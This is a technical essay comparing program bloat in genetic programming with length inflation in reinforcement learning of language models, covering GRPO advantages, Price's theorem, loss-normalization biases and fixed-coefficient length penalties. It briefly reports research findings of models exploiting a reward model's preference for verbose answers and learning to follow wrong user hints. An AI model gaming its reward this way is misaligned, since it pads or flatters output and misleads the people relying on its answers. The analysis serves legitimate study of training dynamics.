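# Bloat controls in genetic programming and length controls in language-model training compared

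## Program growth in genetic programming and response growth in language models

Genetic programming is a search method that produces computer programs by imitating natural selection. It starts with a population of random programs, runs and scores each one, and builds a new population from pieces of the better scorers. As a side effect, the programs tend to grow over a run without getting better, which the field calls bloat. In reinforcement learning of language models, the model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better-graded answers more likely. The model's responses also tend to get longer as training goes on, often with no matching gain in quality, and recent papers call this length inflation.

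Researchers in both fields have devised controls that count a program's size or a response's length against it. The genetic programming controls date from the early 1990s, so their users have had time to learn where they fail. That experience helps people who train language models only if the newer controls are the same methods under different names.

### Genetic programming and bloat

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) gives the example max(x + x, x + 3y). The function max is the root, the additions and the multiplication are below it, and the variables and constants are the leaves. The program can be written with each function in front of its arguments, as `(max (+ x x) (+ x (* 3 y)))`. Its size is the number of nodes in the tree, which is nine.

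A run needs a fitness function, which executes a program and gives its behaviour a numerical score. In a curve-fitting problem, the score might measure how closely the program's outputs match a table of known values. The run then repeats a cycle called a generation, in which it measures fitness, chooses parents, and makes children that form the next population.

The most common way to choose a parent is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and takes the fittest. Only rank within the tournament matters, not the margin of victory, so the method amplifies small differences in fitness and also stops a single outstanding program from dominating the next generation. Subtree crossover then picks a random node in each of two parents and, in a copy of the first, replaces the subtree at that node with a copy of the second parent's subtree. Standard crossover doesn't keep the child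 to its parent's size. If it replaces `(* 3 y)`, which has three nodes, in the nine-node program above with a subtree of seven, the child has thirteen nodes. Some children come instead from mutation, which randomly alters part of one parent.

In the early 1990s researchers noticed that average program size often stayed roughly level for some generations and then rose fast, with no corresponding rise in fitness. Poli and colleagues define bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". The qualification matters because runs start from small random programs, and if the problem needs a large one, programs have to grow before fitness can improve. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) describes bloat as size that keeps increasing after improvements in training fitness have saturated, which is easier to check against the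 record of a run. The same paper gives a statistical reason to worry about bloat: larger trees widen the class of functions being searched, which may raise the risk of overfitting. Large programs also take more computation to run in every generation.

The added code often has no effect on the result. In the fragment `(+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9)))`, the computer adds 9 to x, multiplies the sum by zero and adds 4, so the result is 4 whatever x is. The fragment has seven nodes, but the single node `4` would give the same result. Genetic programmers would call `(+ x 9)` inactive code, meaning code that never runs or whose output the program discards. Replacing it with a subtree of five hundred nodes would not change the fitness. Several theories of why bloat happens start from that fact.

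Bloat seems able to occur without breeding. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009), a study of evolving sequences of software agents, describes it as inherent in search over discrete structures of variable length. This includes methods with no population, such as simulated annealing, which improves a single candidate by random changes. A language model's response is also a discrete structure of variable length, so the comparison is reasonable to attempt, although the study's general remark predates these models and is not evidence about them.

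### Reinforcement learning and length inflation

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. A prompt therefore has many possible responses of different lengths, and reinforcement learning changes their probabilities.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the common form of the training loop in four steps. The model first samples a group of responses to one prompt. Each response then receives a reward. In mathematics and programming the reward usually comes from a checker, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. For open-ended conversation it comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which responses people prefer. The third step turns rewards into advantages, which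 measure how each response did relative to the rest of its group. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) the formula is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th response and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Take a group of eight in which two responses are correct, with reward 1, and six are wrong, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt give the update no direction.

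The last step, the update, adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a paragraph of repetition in a correct response gets the same credit as the steps that produced the answer, much as inactive code in a fit program is copied along with the code that makes it fit.

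In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) define length inflation as a tendency of models trained this way to produce needlessly long outputs, which raise the cost of use without a proportional gain in quality. When a reward model scores the outputs, they attribute the inflation to the language model exploiting the reward model's bias toward verbose answers. When a checker scores them, they attribute it to the language model writing much more reasoning for a slightly better chance of being right.

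The growth can be quick. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses from Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps of GRPO, although the reward already penalized long correct answers. The table below shows mean length and score on standard benchmarks before and after GRPO. The Phi-4 rows are from Shrivastava and colleagues and the others are from Li and colleagues.

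| Model and benchmark | Mean tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval (chat) | 737 → 1,993 | 40.1 → 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto (chat) | 1,171 → 2,343 | 77.2 → 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, MATH500 (mathematics) | 3,994 → 5,006 | 92.1 → 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13,213 → 11,079 | 52.4 → 57.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA (science questions) | 6,600 → 10,700 | 67.0 → 67.5 |
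| Phi-4-reasoning, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10,300 → 13,900 | 57.7 → 56.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 10,900 → 14,800 | 64.2 → 72.4 |

The first row is a very clear case of inflation because responses nearly tripled in length and the score fell. The MATH500 row is almost as clear. But the AIME 2024 row shows that training does not always lengthen responses, and the last two rows show that longer responses are not always a waste. Those two rows come from a single training run, in which responses grew by 35 and 36 percent. Scores rose eight points on competition mathematics but fell one point on programming, which was absent from the training data. Whether growth counts as inflation therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

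Whether growth is justified also depends on the alternative. Qwen3-8B gained thirteen points on Arena-Hard-Auto while doubling its response length, but the same model trained with a length control reached 92.8 at 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require the growth. The word "significant" in genetic programming's definition of bloat raises the same difficulty, because a before-and-after comparison does not show how large a program needed to be.

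Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) come closer to answering that question in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, because they trained families of models that differed almost only in their length controls. In many of these families, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best run with a length penalty scored 24.7 percent at around 6,600 tokens, while the run without one scored 19.5 percent at over 12,000.

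They also sampled many answers to each problem and took the most frequent one. As responses got longer, the answers varied more, but the most frequent one was right more often, even at lengths where single answers were getting worse. So, unlike the idle `(+ x 9)`, the tokens past the peak had a benefit that a score based on single answers does not measure. A researcher who scores by majority vote would put the start of inflation at a greater length.

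### What corresponds to what

The comparison of controls rests on the following pairs.

| Genetic programming | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Program | Response |
| Fitness | Reward |
| Population | Group sampled for one prompt, or the model's distribution over responses |
| Generation | Update |
| Size in nodes | Length in tokens |

A population in genetic programming corresponds to both the group of sampled responses and the model's distribution over responses in language-model training. Some bloat controls need population statistics, such as the average size of the current programs, and the equivalent statistics for responses come from the group. A population also carries the results of selection into the next generation. The group is discarded after use, so in a language model the distribution over responses carries those results forward. The model also uses one set of parameters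 for thousands of prompts, while a typical genetic programming run works on one problem. These shared parameters are presumably why Phi-4-reasoning wrote longer programs after training on mathematics alone, an effect with no counterpart in a population evolved for a single problem.

The pairing of generation with update has some mathematics behind it. Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation, in which the share $p_i$ of each type changes in proportion to the gap between its fitness $f_i$ and the average $\bar{f}$:

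$$\dot{p}_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Rad and colleagues derive an equation of the same family for GRPO. They sort responses to a prompt into good and bad, write $p$ for the probability of a bad one, and take a type's fitness to be its average advantage. With learning rate $\eta$, the bad share then follows

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,(f_{\text{good}} - f_{\text{bad}})$$

and they liken GRPO to natural selection on that basis. For two types, though, the replicator equation has $p(1-p)$ where this one has its square. The direction is the same and the speed is not. When one response in a hundred is bad, the additional factor is about 0.01, so for the same gap in fitness, and leaving the learning rate aside, GRPO removes the remaining bad responses about a hundred times more slowly.

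*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports that plain gradient ascent on a set of probabilities gives an equation that resembles the replicator equation but does not quite match it. An exact match requires natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move instead of how far the parameters move. Tournament selection is not an exact match either, because it uses fitness ranks and ignores the size of fitness differences. So an update is a kind of selection, but one should not expect a number of generations to translate into a number of training steps.

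Genetic programming and language-model training also differ in how new material enters. Crossover assembles programs that no member of the population contained. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, a kind of response with zero probability stays at zero, and training only changes the probabilities of what the model could already write. Any explanation of growth that depends on how crossover works therefore needs separate evidence before it can be applied to language-model responses.

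Of the paired terms, nodes and tokens correspond least closely. Both are discrete parts that can be counted, and more of either means more computation. In a tree, however, one can often prove that a part is inactive, such as a subtree multiplied by zero. One cannot prove this for tokens in a response in the same way, because each token affects the probabilities of all the tokens after it. Shrivastava and colleagues describe many of the extra tokens as filler, repetitive text that makes no real progress, but that is a judgement about how the text reads, and deleting the filler might still change the answer.

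No paper appears to have compared bloat controls in genetic programming with length controls in language-model training. *Rate or Fate?* comes closest to linking the two fields, but it studies graders that make mistakes, not length. Li and colleagues tabulate six earlier rules for working length into the reward, all from language-model research. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* interprets parsimony pressure, the general name for rules that favour smaller programs, as a way of limiting tree complexity, but it covers only genetic programming. The individual controls and their measured effects are documented, but any claim that a control in one field corresponds to one in the other is an inference from their definitions.

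A claim that two controls correspond needs a test, since their names are a poor guide. Two controls correspond if, given the same scores and lengths, they change the pressure on length in the same way. Pressure on length is how much a candidate's chance of being selected or reinforced depends on its length when its score stays fixed. The test is to compare how each control changes the standing of every candidate in a list, given each candidate's score and length. It helps to include edge cases, such as lists where every candidate fails or all succeed equally. The test covers a single round of selection because growth speeds differ too much for whole runs to be comparable.

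The term "length penalty" can refer to methods that are not equivalent, and the difference shows when every candidate in a list has failed. A penalty subtracted from every candidate's score in proportion to its length still favours the shortest failure, whereas a penalty applied only to correct answers has no effect.

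## How selection changes average length

Pressure on length applies to individual candidates, but the curve a practitioner watches during a run shows average length. A short piece of algebra relates the two. Genetic programming researchers worked it out for program size, and nearly the same algebra holds for the length of a language model's responses.

### The size evolution equation

Let $\mu(t)$ be the average program size in generation $t$, and let $p(\ell,t)$ be the probability that selection picks a parent of size $\ell$. Poli and colleagues give the expected average in the next generation as

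$$E[\mu(t+1)] = \sum_\ell \ell\, p(\ell,t)$$

The right-hand side is the average size of the parents that selection picks. It has no term for crossover, even though crossover is the step that changes program sizes.

Crossover drops out of the equation because it moves nodes from one program to another without creating any. When the nine-node program from the previous section gives up a subtree of three nodes and receives one of seven, the child is four nodes larger than that parent. If the parents were chosen in the opposite order, with the same crossover points, the child would be four nodes smaller than the other parent. The two cases cancel on average if they are equally likely. Poli and colleagues' equation therefore requires crossover to be symmetric, meaning that the probability of choosing particular crossover points doesn't depend on which parent came first. Standard subtree crossover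 meets this condition, but size-fair crossover, which picks a subtree in the first parent and then limits the size of its replacement from the second, does not.

Subtracting the current average gives the expected growth in one generation,

$$E[\mu(t+1)-\mu(t)] = \sum_\ell \ell\,\big(p(\ell,t)-\Phi(\ell,t)\big)$$

where $\Phi(\ell,t)$ is the share of the population that has size $\ell$. If selection picks every size as often as its share would suggest, the average stays where it is. For programs to grow, selection has to pick some large sizes more often than their share and some small sizes less often. Poli and colleagues are careful to say that this doesn't explain bloat. It limits the possible explanations, because an account that describes only what crossover does to trees is unfinished until it also shows why selection then favours the larger ones.

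### Price's theorem and a group of four

The equation leaves open how selection depends on fitness. Suppose that a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, so that program $i$ in a population of $N$ has probability $f_i/(N\bar f)$. Putting that into the equation gives

$$E[\mu(t+1)-\mu(t)] = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i\ell_i}{\bar f}-\mu(t) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell)}{\bar f}$$

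The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. The biologist George Price published the general form of this result in 1970, for any measurable trait under natural selection. The full equation has a second term, called transmission, for the average change in the trait between parent and offspring. When the trait is size, the expected transmission term is zero under symmetric crossover, but not necessarily under other operators. For example, hoist mutation replaces a subtree with a piece of itself, so the child is always smaller than its parent, whatever the parent's fitness.

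Four responses to one prompt illustrate the theorem, and the same example will serve for the controls. The responses have lengths of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens and rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. In hundreds of tokens, the average length is 5, the variance of length is 5, and the covariance of reward and length is 0.5. The average reward is also 0.5, so the theorem gives a change in average length of 0.5/0.5 = 1, or 100 tokens. Direct counting gives the same result, since selection in proportion to reward picks the 400-token and 800-token responses equally often and never picks the others, which raises the average from 500 to 600 tokens.

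When rewards are only 0 or 1, the covariance has a simpler form. If $q$ is the share of correct responses, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,\ell) = q(1-q)\,(\bar\ell_{\text{correct}}-\bar\ell_{\text{wrong}})$$

which here is 0.25 × (6 − 4) = 0.5. With a checker as the grader, then, the direction of the pressure depends only on whether the correct responses to a prompt are longer, on average, than the wrong ones. Its strength also depends on how evenly the group splits, and it disappears when every response succeeds or every response fails.

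How much the average length changes depends on the selection scheme. A tournament of two, drawn with replacement and with ties settled at random, picks a correct response 75% of the time. The average after selection is then 0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 400 = 550 tokens, an increase half as large as under proportional selection.

### The covariance rule for policy updates

A language model has no parents to pick, but its update also shifts weight among candidates. Suppose an update multiplies the probability $p_i$ of each response by $e^{\eta A_i}$, where $A_i$ is the response's advantage and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The new average length is

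$$\bar\ell(\eta)=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,e^{\eta A_i}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i p_i\,e^{\eta A_i}}$$

and differentiating at $\eta=0$ gives

$$\frac{d\bar\ell}{d\eta}\bigg|_{\eta=0}=\sum_i p_iA_i\ell_i-\Big(\sum_i p_iA_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i p_i\ell_i\Big)=\operatorname{Cov}(A,\ell)$$

Average length initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance of advantage and length. Unlike Price's theorem, this rule does not divide by average fitness, because $\eta$ already sets how strongly the update responds to differences in advantage.

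In the group of four, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1, and their covariance with length is 100. A step of $\eta = 0.1$ should add about 10 tokens, and the full formula gives an average of 510 to the nearest token. At $\eta = 1$, the rule gives 600 and the full formula gives 576. No step can raise the average above 600, the value at which the wrong responses have zero probability.

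Advantages average to zero within each group, so with many prompts the rule averages the covariances inside the groups and ignores differences between them. The effect on length therefore depends on how the longer responses to a problem score compared with the shorter responses to the same problem. Hard problems may well get long responses and low rewards, but that relation doesn't push length up or down. A genetic programming run works on one problem, so the distinction between within-group and between-group differences doesn't arise there.

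Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact version that doesn't assume any particular kind of update. They let $\omega$ be the ratio of a response's probability after a training step to its probability before, and $s$ the amount of some trait in the response. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

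which is Price's equation again, with selection first and transmission second. The transmission term covers cases where the same response would get a different trait score after the update. That can happen when the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network. It can't happen with length, because a given text has the same number of tokens whichever version of the model produced it. On a fixed set of prompts, the change in average length is therefore exactly $\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,\ell)$.

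Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on other traits. In one experiment, they used a group-relative method to train a half-billion-parameter model on four-option arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test, while it ignored the hints when those in training were right 10 or 25 percent of the time. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time carries no information, so agreeing with it has no covariance with reward. The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

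Hitchhiking occurs when a trait becomes more or less common because it accompanies reward, although the reward doesn't target it. Length could increase this way if filler in a correct answer is rewarded along with the answer.

A second experiment shows that such a covariance can be short-lived. Soubki and colleagues followed fifteen internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model through 20 training steps on school mathematics problems. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, but most of the change had happened by steps three to five, while accuracy on the training batches kept improving. Likewise, a covariance between reward and length at the start of a run indicates which way length will move in the first few steps, but it is poor evidence of which way length will move at the hundredth. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account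 for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them.

Other recent work also treats training as selection among traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits each update into selection, which reweights sequences the model already produces, and transmission, which moves it toward new ones. "Selection" has a different meaning in Soubki and colleagues' equation, where a move toward different responses counts as selection as long as the old model gave them some probability.

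### Why the rule is approximate for a neural network

The exact equation requires $\omega$, which is unknown until after the update. The rule with $\operatorname{Cov}(A,\ell)$ requires only a group's rewards and lengths, but it assumes that the update multiplies probabilities by $e^{\eta A}$, which is only roughly true for a neural network.

One source of error appears even without a network. Imagine a model that is just a table, with one adjustable score for each possible response and probabilities that follow from the scores. Plain gradient ascent raises each score in proportion to the response's advantage times its current probability, so common responses get a larger adjustment than rare ones. The initial rate of change in average length becomes

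$$\sum_i p_i^2\,A_i\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

in place of the covariance, which has $p_i$ where this has $p_i^2$. If the four responses are equally likely, the only effect is a slower change. But give them probabilities of 10, 50, 20 and 20 percent, in order of length. Correct responses are still longer on average, at 514 tokens against 467, so the covariance rule predicts growth. Gradient ascent makes the average fall at first, because half the probability sits on the correct 400-token response, which is shorter than the average of 500 and gets the largest boost.

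A real network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so making one more probable also affects others that resemble it, including answers to prompts outside the batch. Training code usually limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and the optimizer rescales the gradient before applying it. A group of eight responses also gives a noisy estimate of the covariance.

The difference between the two covariances can help locate the cause of a change in length. Anyone with two neighbouring checkpoints and a fixed set of prompts can estimate both. By construction, $\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,\ell)$ accounts for all of the change in length, so it can't identify a cause. $\operatorname{Cov}(A,\ell)$ covers only the part that comes directly from the reward. If responses grow while advantage and length have zero or negative covariance, the cause is probably elsewhere in the training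 procedure.

The prompts have to stay fixed because a change in the training data can look like selection. The Reflection Team (2026), in *Beam Model Technical Report*, changed the mix of tasks five times during one training run with a length penalty. Median response length varied by at most a third within each phase, and by less than 5 percent in the phases after the midpoint. The larger shifts came when the mix moved toward longer tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, similarly cautions that its own curves reflect what the batches contained and don't establish that the models used more or fewer tokens on a given task.

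### Why programs grow

Theories of bloat have to explain why size and fitness covary positively when the fitness function does not include size. Poli and colleagues describe four such theories.

The replication accuracy theory, which McPhee and Miller proposed in 1995, holds that extra code protects programs from the effects of crossover. Crossover at a point in active code usually changes what a program does, while crossover in inactive code has no effect on its behaviour. In a program with ten active and ten inactive nodes, a random crossover point falls in active code half the time. With ninety inactive nodes, the chance drops to one in ten. The inactive nodes don't make the program fitter, but more of its children survive crossover intact, and those children are large. They tend to be fitter than the damaged children of smaller programs, which produces the covariance between length and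 fitness.

According to Soule and Foster's removal bias theory (1998), inactive code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees. Crossover can remove such a subtree without harm, and the subtree it inserts is larger on average. Children that keep their parent's fitness therefore tend to be larger than the parent. Total size is still conserved across all the children, as the size evolution equation requires, but those that lost a large subtree have mostly lost active code, and selection removes them.

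Langdon and Poli (1997) attribute growth to the number of long programs available. Above a certain size, the distribution of fitness hardly changes with size, while the number of possible programs grows exponentially. For programs built from NAND gates on three inputs, for example, the share that computes each of the 256 possible functions settles to a constant as the programs get larger. So there are far more long programs than short ones at any given fitness, and a search will find more of them. This argument is missing a step, however. According to the size evolution equation, if size and fitness were unrelated within the population, selection would pick each size in proportion to its share and the average wouldn't change, however many long programs exist. The theory presumably also requires that most altered programs that still match their parents' fitness are long.

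The crossover bias theory, from Dignum, Poli and colleagues in 2007, was designed to agree with the equation. Crossover does not change the average program size, but it changes the spread of sizes, and repeated crossover produces many tiny programs, some with only a single node. In nearly all practical problems, tiny programs cannot score well, so programs of above-average size have an advantage and the average rises. Crossover then produces more tiny programs in the next generation, so larger programs keep their advantage.

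The first two theories depend on inactive code, and the evidence for its role is mixed. Banzhaf and Langdon (2002) built a model that tracked only each program's fitness and its amounts of active and inactive code. The model had no trees, and its mutations favoured neither growth nor shrinkage, yet it showed many of the effects seen in real runs. Inactive code may therefore be enough to produce growth. In *Code Growth Is Not Caused by Introns* (introns are code without effect), Luke (2000) prevented one kind of inactive code from spreading in actual runs, and the trees grew more. He concluded that tree growth causes inactive code to accumulate, the reverse of the usual explanation. The experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from inactive code, but it shows that growth doesn't depend on the spread of that particular kind. When Poli and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2008, the field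 still had no generally accepted theory of code growth.

Little of this carries over to language models, because most of it depends on crossover. The closest equivalent to crossover damage is an unlucky token during sampling. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that long responses bring many chances to draw an improbable token, which can derail the reasoning or spoil a call to an external tool. A program usually undergoes one crossover per child, so inactive nodes make that crossover less likely to hit active ones. Sampling can go wrong at every token, so each extra token adds risk, and extra tokens protect a response only if they do something useful, such as catching an earlier mistake.

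The crossover bias theory fails to transfer for a different reason. Responses that end before giving an answer get low rewards, which raises the average length. But the update also makes such responses rarer, and nothing in the training loop keeps producing them the way crossover keeps producing tiny programs. The pressure toward longer responses should fade once the model stops cutting its answers short.

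Just as there are more long programs than short ones, there are vastly more long texts than short ones. But a model doesn't sample texts uniformly, so this abundance alone has no effect. It might matter if training deliberately rewarded randomness in the model's choice of tokens, because long responses can vary much more than short ones.

### Why responses grow

Some causes of longer responses act through the reward and so show up in $\operatorname{Cov}(A,\ell)$. The simplest is a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores, which Li and colleagues say causes length inflation in chat training. None of the four theories of bloat describes anything like this, because an ordinary fitness function doesn't reward size. Soubki and colleagues describe a closer parallel in birds. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson cut feathers from the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds and glued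 them onto others. The males with longer tails had more mating success, though Andersson found no sign that tail length affected how well they held territory. A similar test for a reward model is to pad a response with sentences that add nothing and score it again. If the score goes up, the model is rewarding length itself. A checker that checks only the final answer would score both versions the same.

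A checker can still produce a positive covariance between length and reward when longer reasoning is more often right. This closely resembles the useful growth early in a genetic programming run. How much of the extra reasoning is useful is a separate question that belongs with the drawbacks of shortening.

Hitchhiking also produces a positive covariance, even when the extra tokens do nothing. In Soubki and colleagues' simplest test, a table-based model chose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that had no effect on reward but could correlate with quality. Over 2,000 updates under the same reward rule, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Filler in a correct response resembles inactive code only in that both are copied along with the useful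 parts. The replication accuracy theory also requires inactive code to protect offspring, and filler has no known protective role.

A length penalty can counter all of these causes because it lowers the covariance between reward and length, whatever produced it. For the same reason, it penalizes useful reasoning as well as filler.

Other causes act after the reward has been computed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced one to GRPO's loss, which divides each response's contribution by the response's length so that long responses don't dominate the update. As a result, each token in a long response has less effect on the update. Long wrong responses are penalized less per token than short wrong ones, and short correct responses are reinforced more per token than long correct ones. Liu and colleagues found that this bias lengthens responses during training,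 especially wrong ones.

The last column below shows the effect for the group of four. It multiplies each advantage by 500 divided by the response's length, so the advantage of a response of average length doesn't change.

| Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage | Effective advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −1 | −2.50 |
| 400 | 1 | +1 | +1.25 |
| 600 | 0 | −1 | −0.83 |
| 800 | 1 | +1 | +0.63 |

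The 200-token failure is now discouraged three times as strongly as the 600-token failure. Under the covariance rule, average length initially grows by about 182 tokens per unit of $\eta$, up from 100.

Dividing by length can also create pressure on average length when the reward alone creates none. Suppose the 200-token and 800-token responses are wrong and the middle two are correct. Reward and length now have zero covariance, yet the effective advantages push the average up by about 130 tokens per unit of $\eta$. Swapping the rewards pushes it down by the same amount. If correct and wrong responses have the same spread of lengths, the wrong responses get longer and the correct ones shorter, and at first these changes cancel in the overall average. The bias therefore doesn't necessarily increase average length from one step to the next. A chart of overall average length can hide the bias,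 but plotting correct and wrong responses separately would show it.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect in PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well a partial response will turn out, and it commonly gives less credit to tokens further from the final reward. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the decline. If one leaves the second network's estimates aside, a token $k$ places before the end of a response with final reward $R$ gets credit $R\lambda^k$. The average over a response of $T$ tokens is

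$$\frac{R\,(1-\lambda^T)}{T\,(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a reward of −1, the average per token is −0.10 for a response of 200 tokens and −0.025 for one of 800. A longer response therefore lowers the loss when it fails and reduces the credit per token when it succeeds. Fatemi and colleagues concluded that PPO favours longer responses when rewards are mostly negative and shorter ones when they are mostly positive. Training on problems that are too hard for the model should then lengthen its responses even if length never helps. They proposed a second phase of training on problems that the model can sometimes solve, which shortened responses. When $\lambda$ equals 1, every token gets the full $R$, and this pressure on length disappears.

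Length growth can spread from one task to another through shared parameters, as it presumably did in Phi-4-reasoning. The reward for the second task's prompts does not cause this growth either.

The theories of bloat include nothing like GRPO's division by length. The closest equivalent in genetic programming is an operator that changes size regardless of fitness, such as hoist mutation. The operator works through transmission and the loss works through selection, but the practical consequence is similar. A strong enough length penalty may outweigh the effect of the division in a given group, but it can't remove it, because the loss also divides the penalized advantages by length. If a penalty gives an 800-token response and an 8,000-token response the same negative advantage, each token of the longer one gets a tenth as much correction. Liu and colleagues removed the bias by changing the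 loss to divide by the same constant for every response instead of by the response's length.

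## Size penalties with a fixed coefficient

The most direct way to lower the covariance between score and length is to subtract something from the score for every node or token. Genetic programmers call this linear parsimony pressure. Selection uses the adjusted fitness

$$f(x) - c\,\ell(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the size of program $x$ and the parsimony coefficient $c$ stays the same for the whole run. The original fitness $f$ still decides whether a program has solved the problem.

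In language-model training, the corresponding control is an additive length penalty. *DLER* (2025), a paper on training with length penalties, gives the usual reward as a correctness reward plus a length term. Li and colleagues write it as

$$R + \lambda S$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $S$ is a score that depends on length, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $S = -\ell$ and $\lambda = c$ the two formulas are identical. Many choices of $S$ are more complicated. Some measure the distance from a target length and others apply only to correct answers, and these put a different pressure on length. The match holds for the plain version, in which every response loses the same amount per token whether or not its answer is right.

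### The penalty applied to four responses

Subtracting $c\,\ell$ from every score changes the covariance in a simple way:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f - c\,\ell,\ \ell) = \operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell) - c\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$$

For the four responses in the previous section, with length measured in hundreds of tokens, the covariance was 0.5 and the variance was 5. The penalized covariance is therefore $0.5 - 5c$, where $c$ is the penalty per hundred tokens. The table gives each response's adjusted score for four values of $c$.

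| Length in tokens | Answer | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | wrong | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 400 | right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 600 | wrong | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 800 | right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Covariance with length | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

A coefficient of 0.05 halves the covariance and 0.1 reduces it to zero. At 0.2 the covariance is negative, and the 200-token wrong answer outscores the 800-token right one. Their scores are equal when $-2c = 1 - 8c$, or $c = 1/6$, and above that value GRPO favors the wrong answer over the right one. At $c = 0.2$ the wrong answer has an advantage of +0.2 and the right answer has −0.2, so the update makes the wrong one more probable and the right one less. Above $c = 1/2$ the shortest wrong answer has the highest score in the group.

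The same penalty formula ranks candidates in the same order under any selection scheme, but the schemes respond differently. Under GRPO, the initial growth in average length falls gradually as $c$ rises, from 100 tokens per unit of $\eta$ with no penalty to 54 at $c = 0.05$ and zero at $c = 0.1$. A tournament of two uses only the ranking, so the average length changes in steps. Without a penalty, the tournament raises the average from 500 tokens to 550. Any coefficient between 0 and 1/6 separates tied responses by length and brings the average back to 500. The average is 425 for coefficients between 1/6 and 1/2, and 375 above 1/2. Doubling $c$ can therefore have no effect on a tournament, or a large effect if it moves $c$ past one of these thresholds.

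### Choosing a coefficient for genetic programming

A size penalty can stop bloat. *Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule, Foster and Dickinson, 1996) found that without a constraint, programs grew indefinitely, whether or not the growth improved the solutions. Of the two remedies it compared, deleting code that had no function and penalizing longer programs, only the penalty limited program size. After the deletions, programs kept growing by adding code that would have had a function if it had run, but never ran.

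The coefficient $c$ is hard to set. Programs still bloat if it is too small, and if it is too large, selection almost ignores fitness and the population converges on extremely small, useless programs. Soule examined parsimony pressure in a dissertation on code growth, and genetic programming researchers cite his work for this failure. The useful range of $c$ depends on the problem, the functions available to the programs and the other settings of the run.

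A coefficient that suits the start of a run may also be wrong for the end. Suppose a curve-fitting run adds a penalty of 1/32 of a unit of error for each node. In early generations, two programs may differ in total error by 10, which it would take 320 extra nodes to offset. Later, when the best programs differ by 0.1, about three nodes offset the difference, so a program that improves the fit by 0.1 but needs four more nodes loses to the shorter one. As differences in fitness shrink, size decides more of the comparisons. Some of this is desirable, since bloat is growth after fitness has levelled off. But a fixed coefficient applies the same penalty per node whether a run has finished improving or still has small improvements to make.

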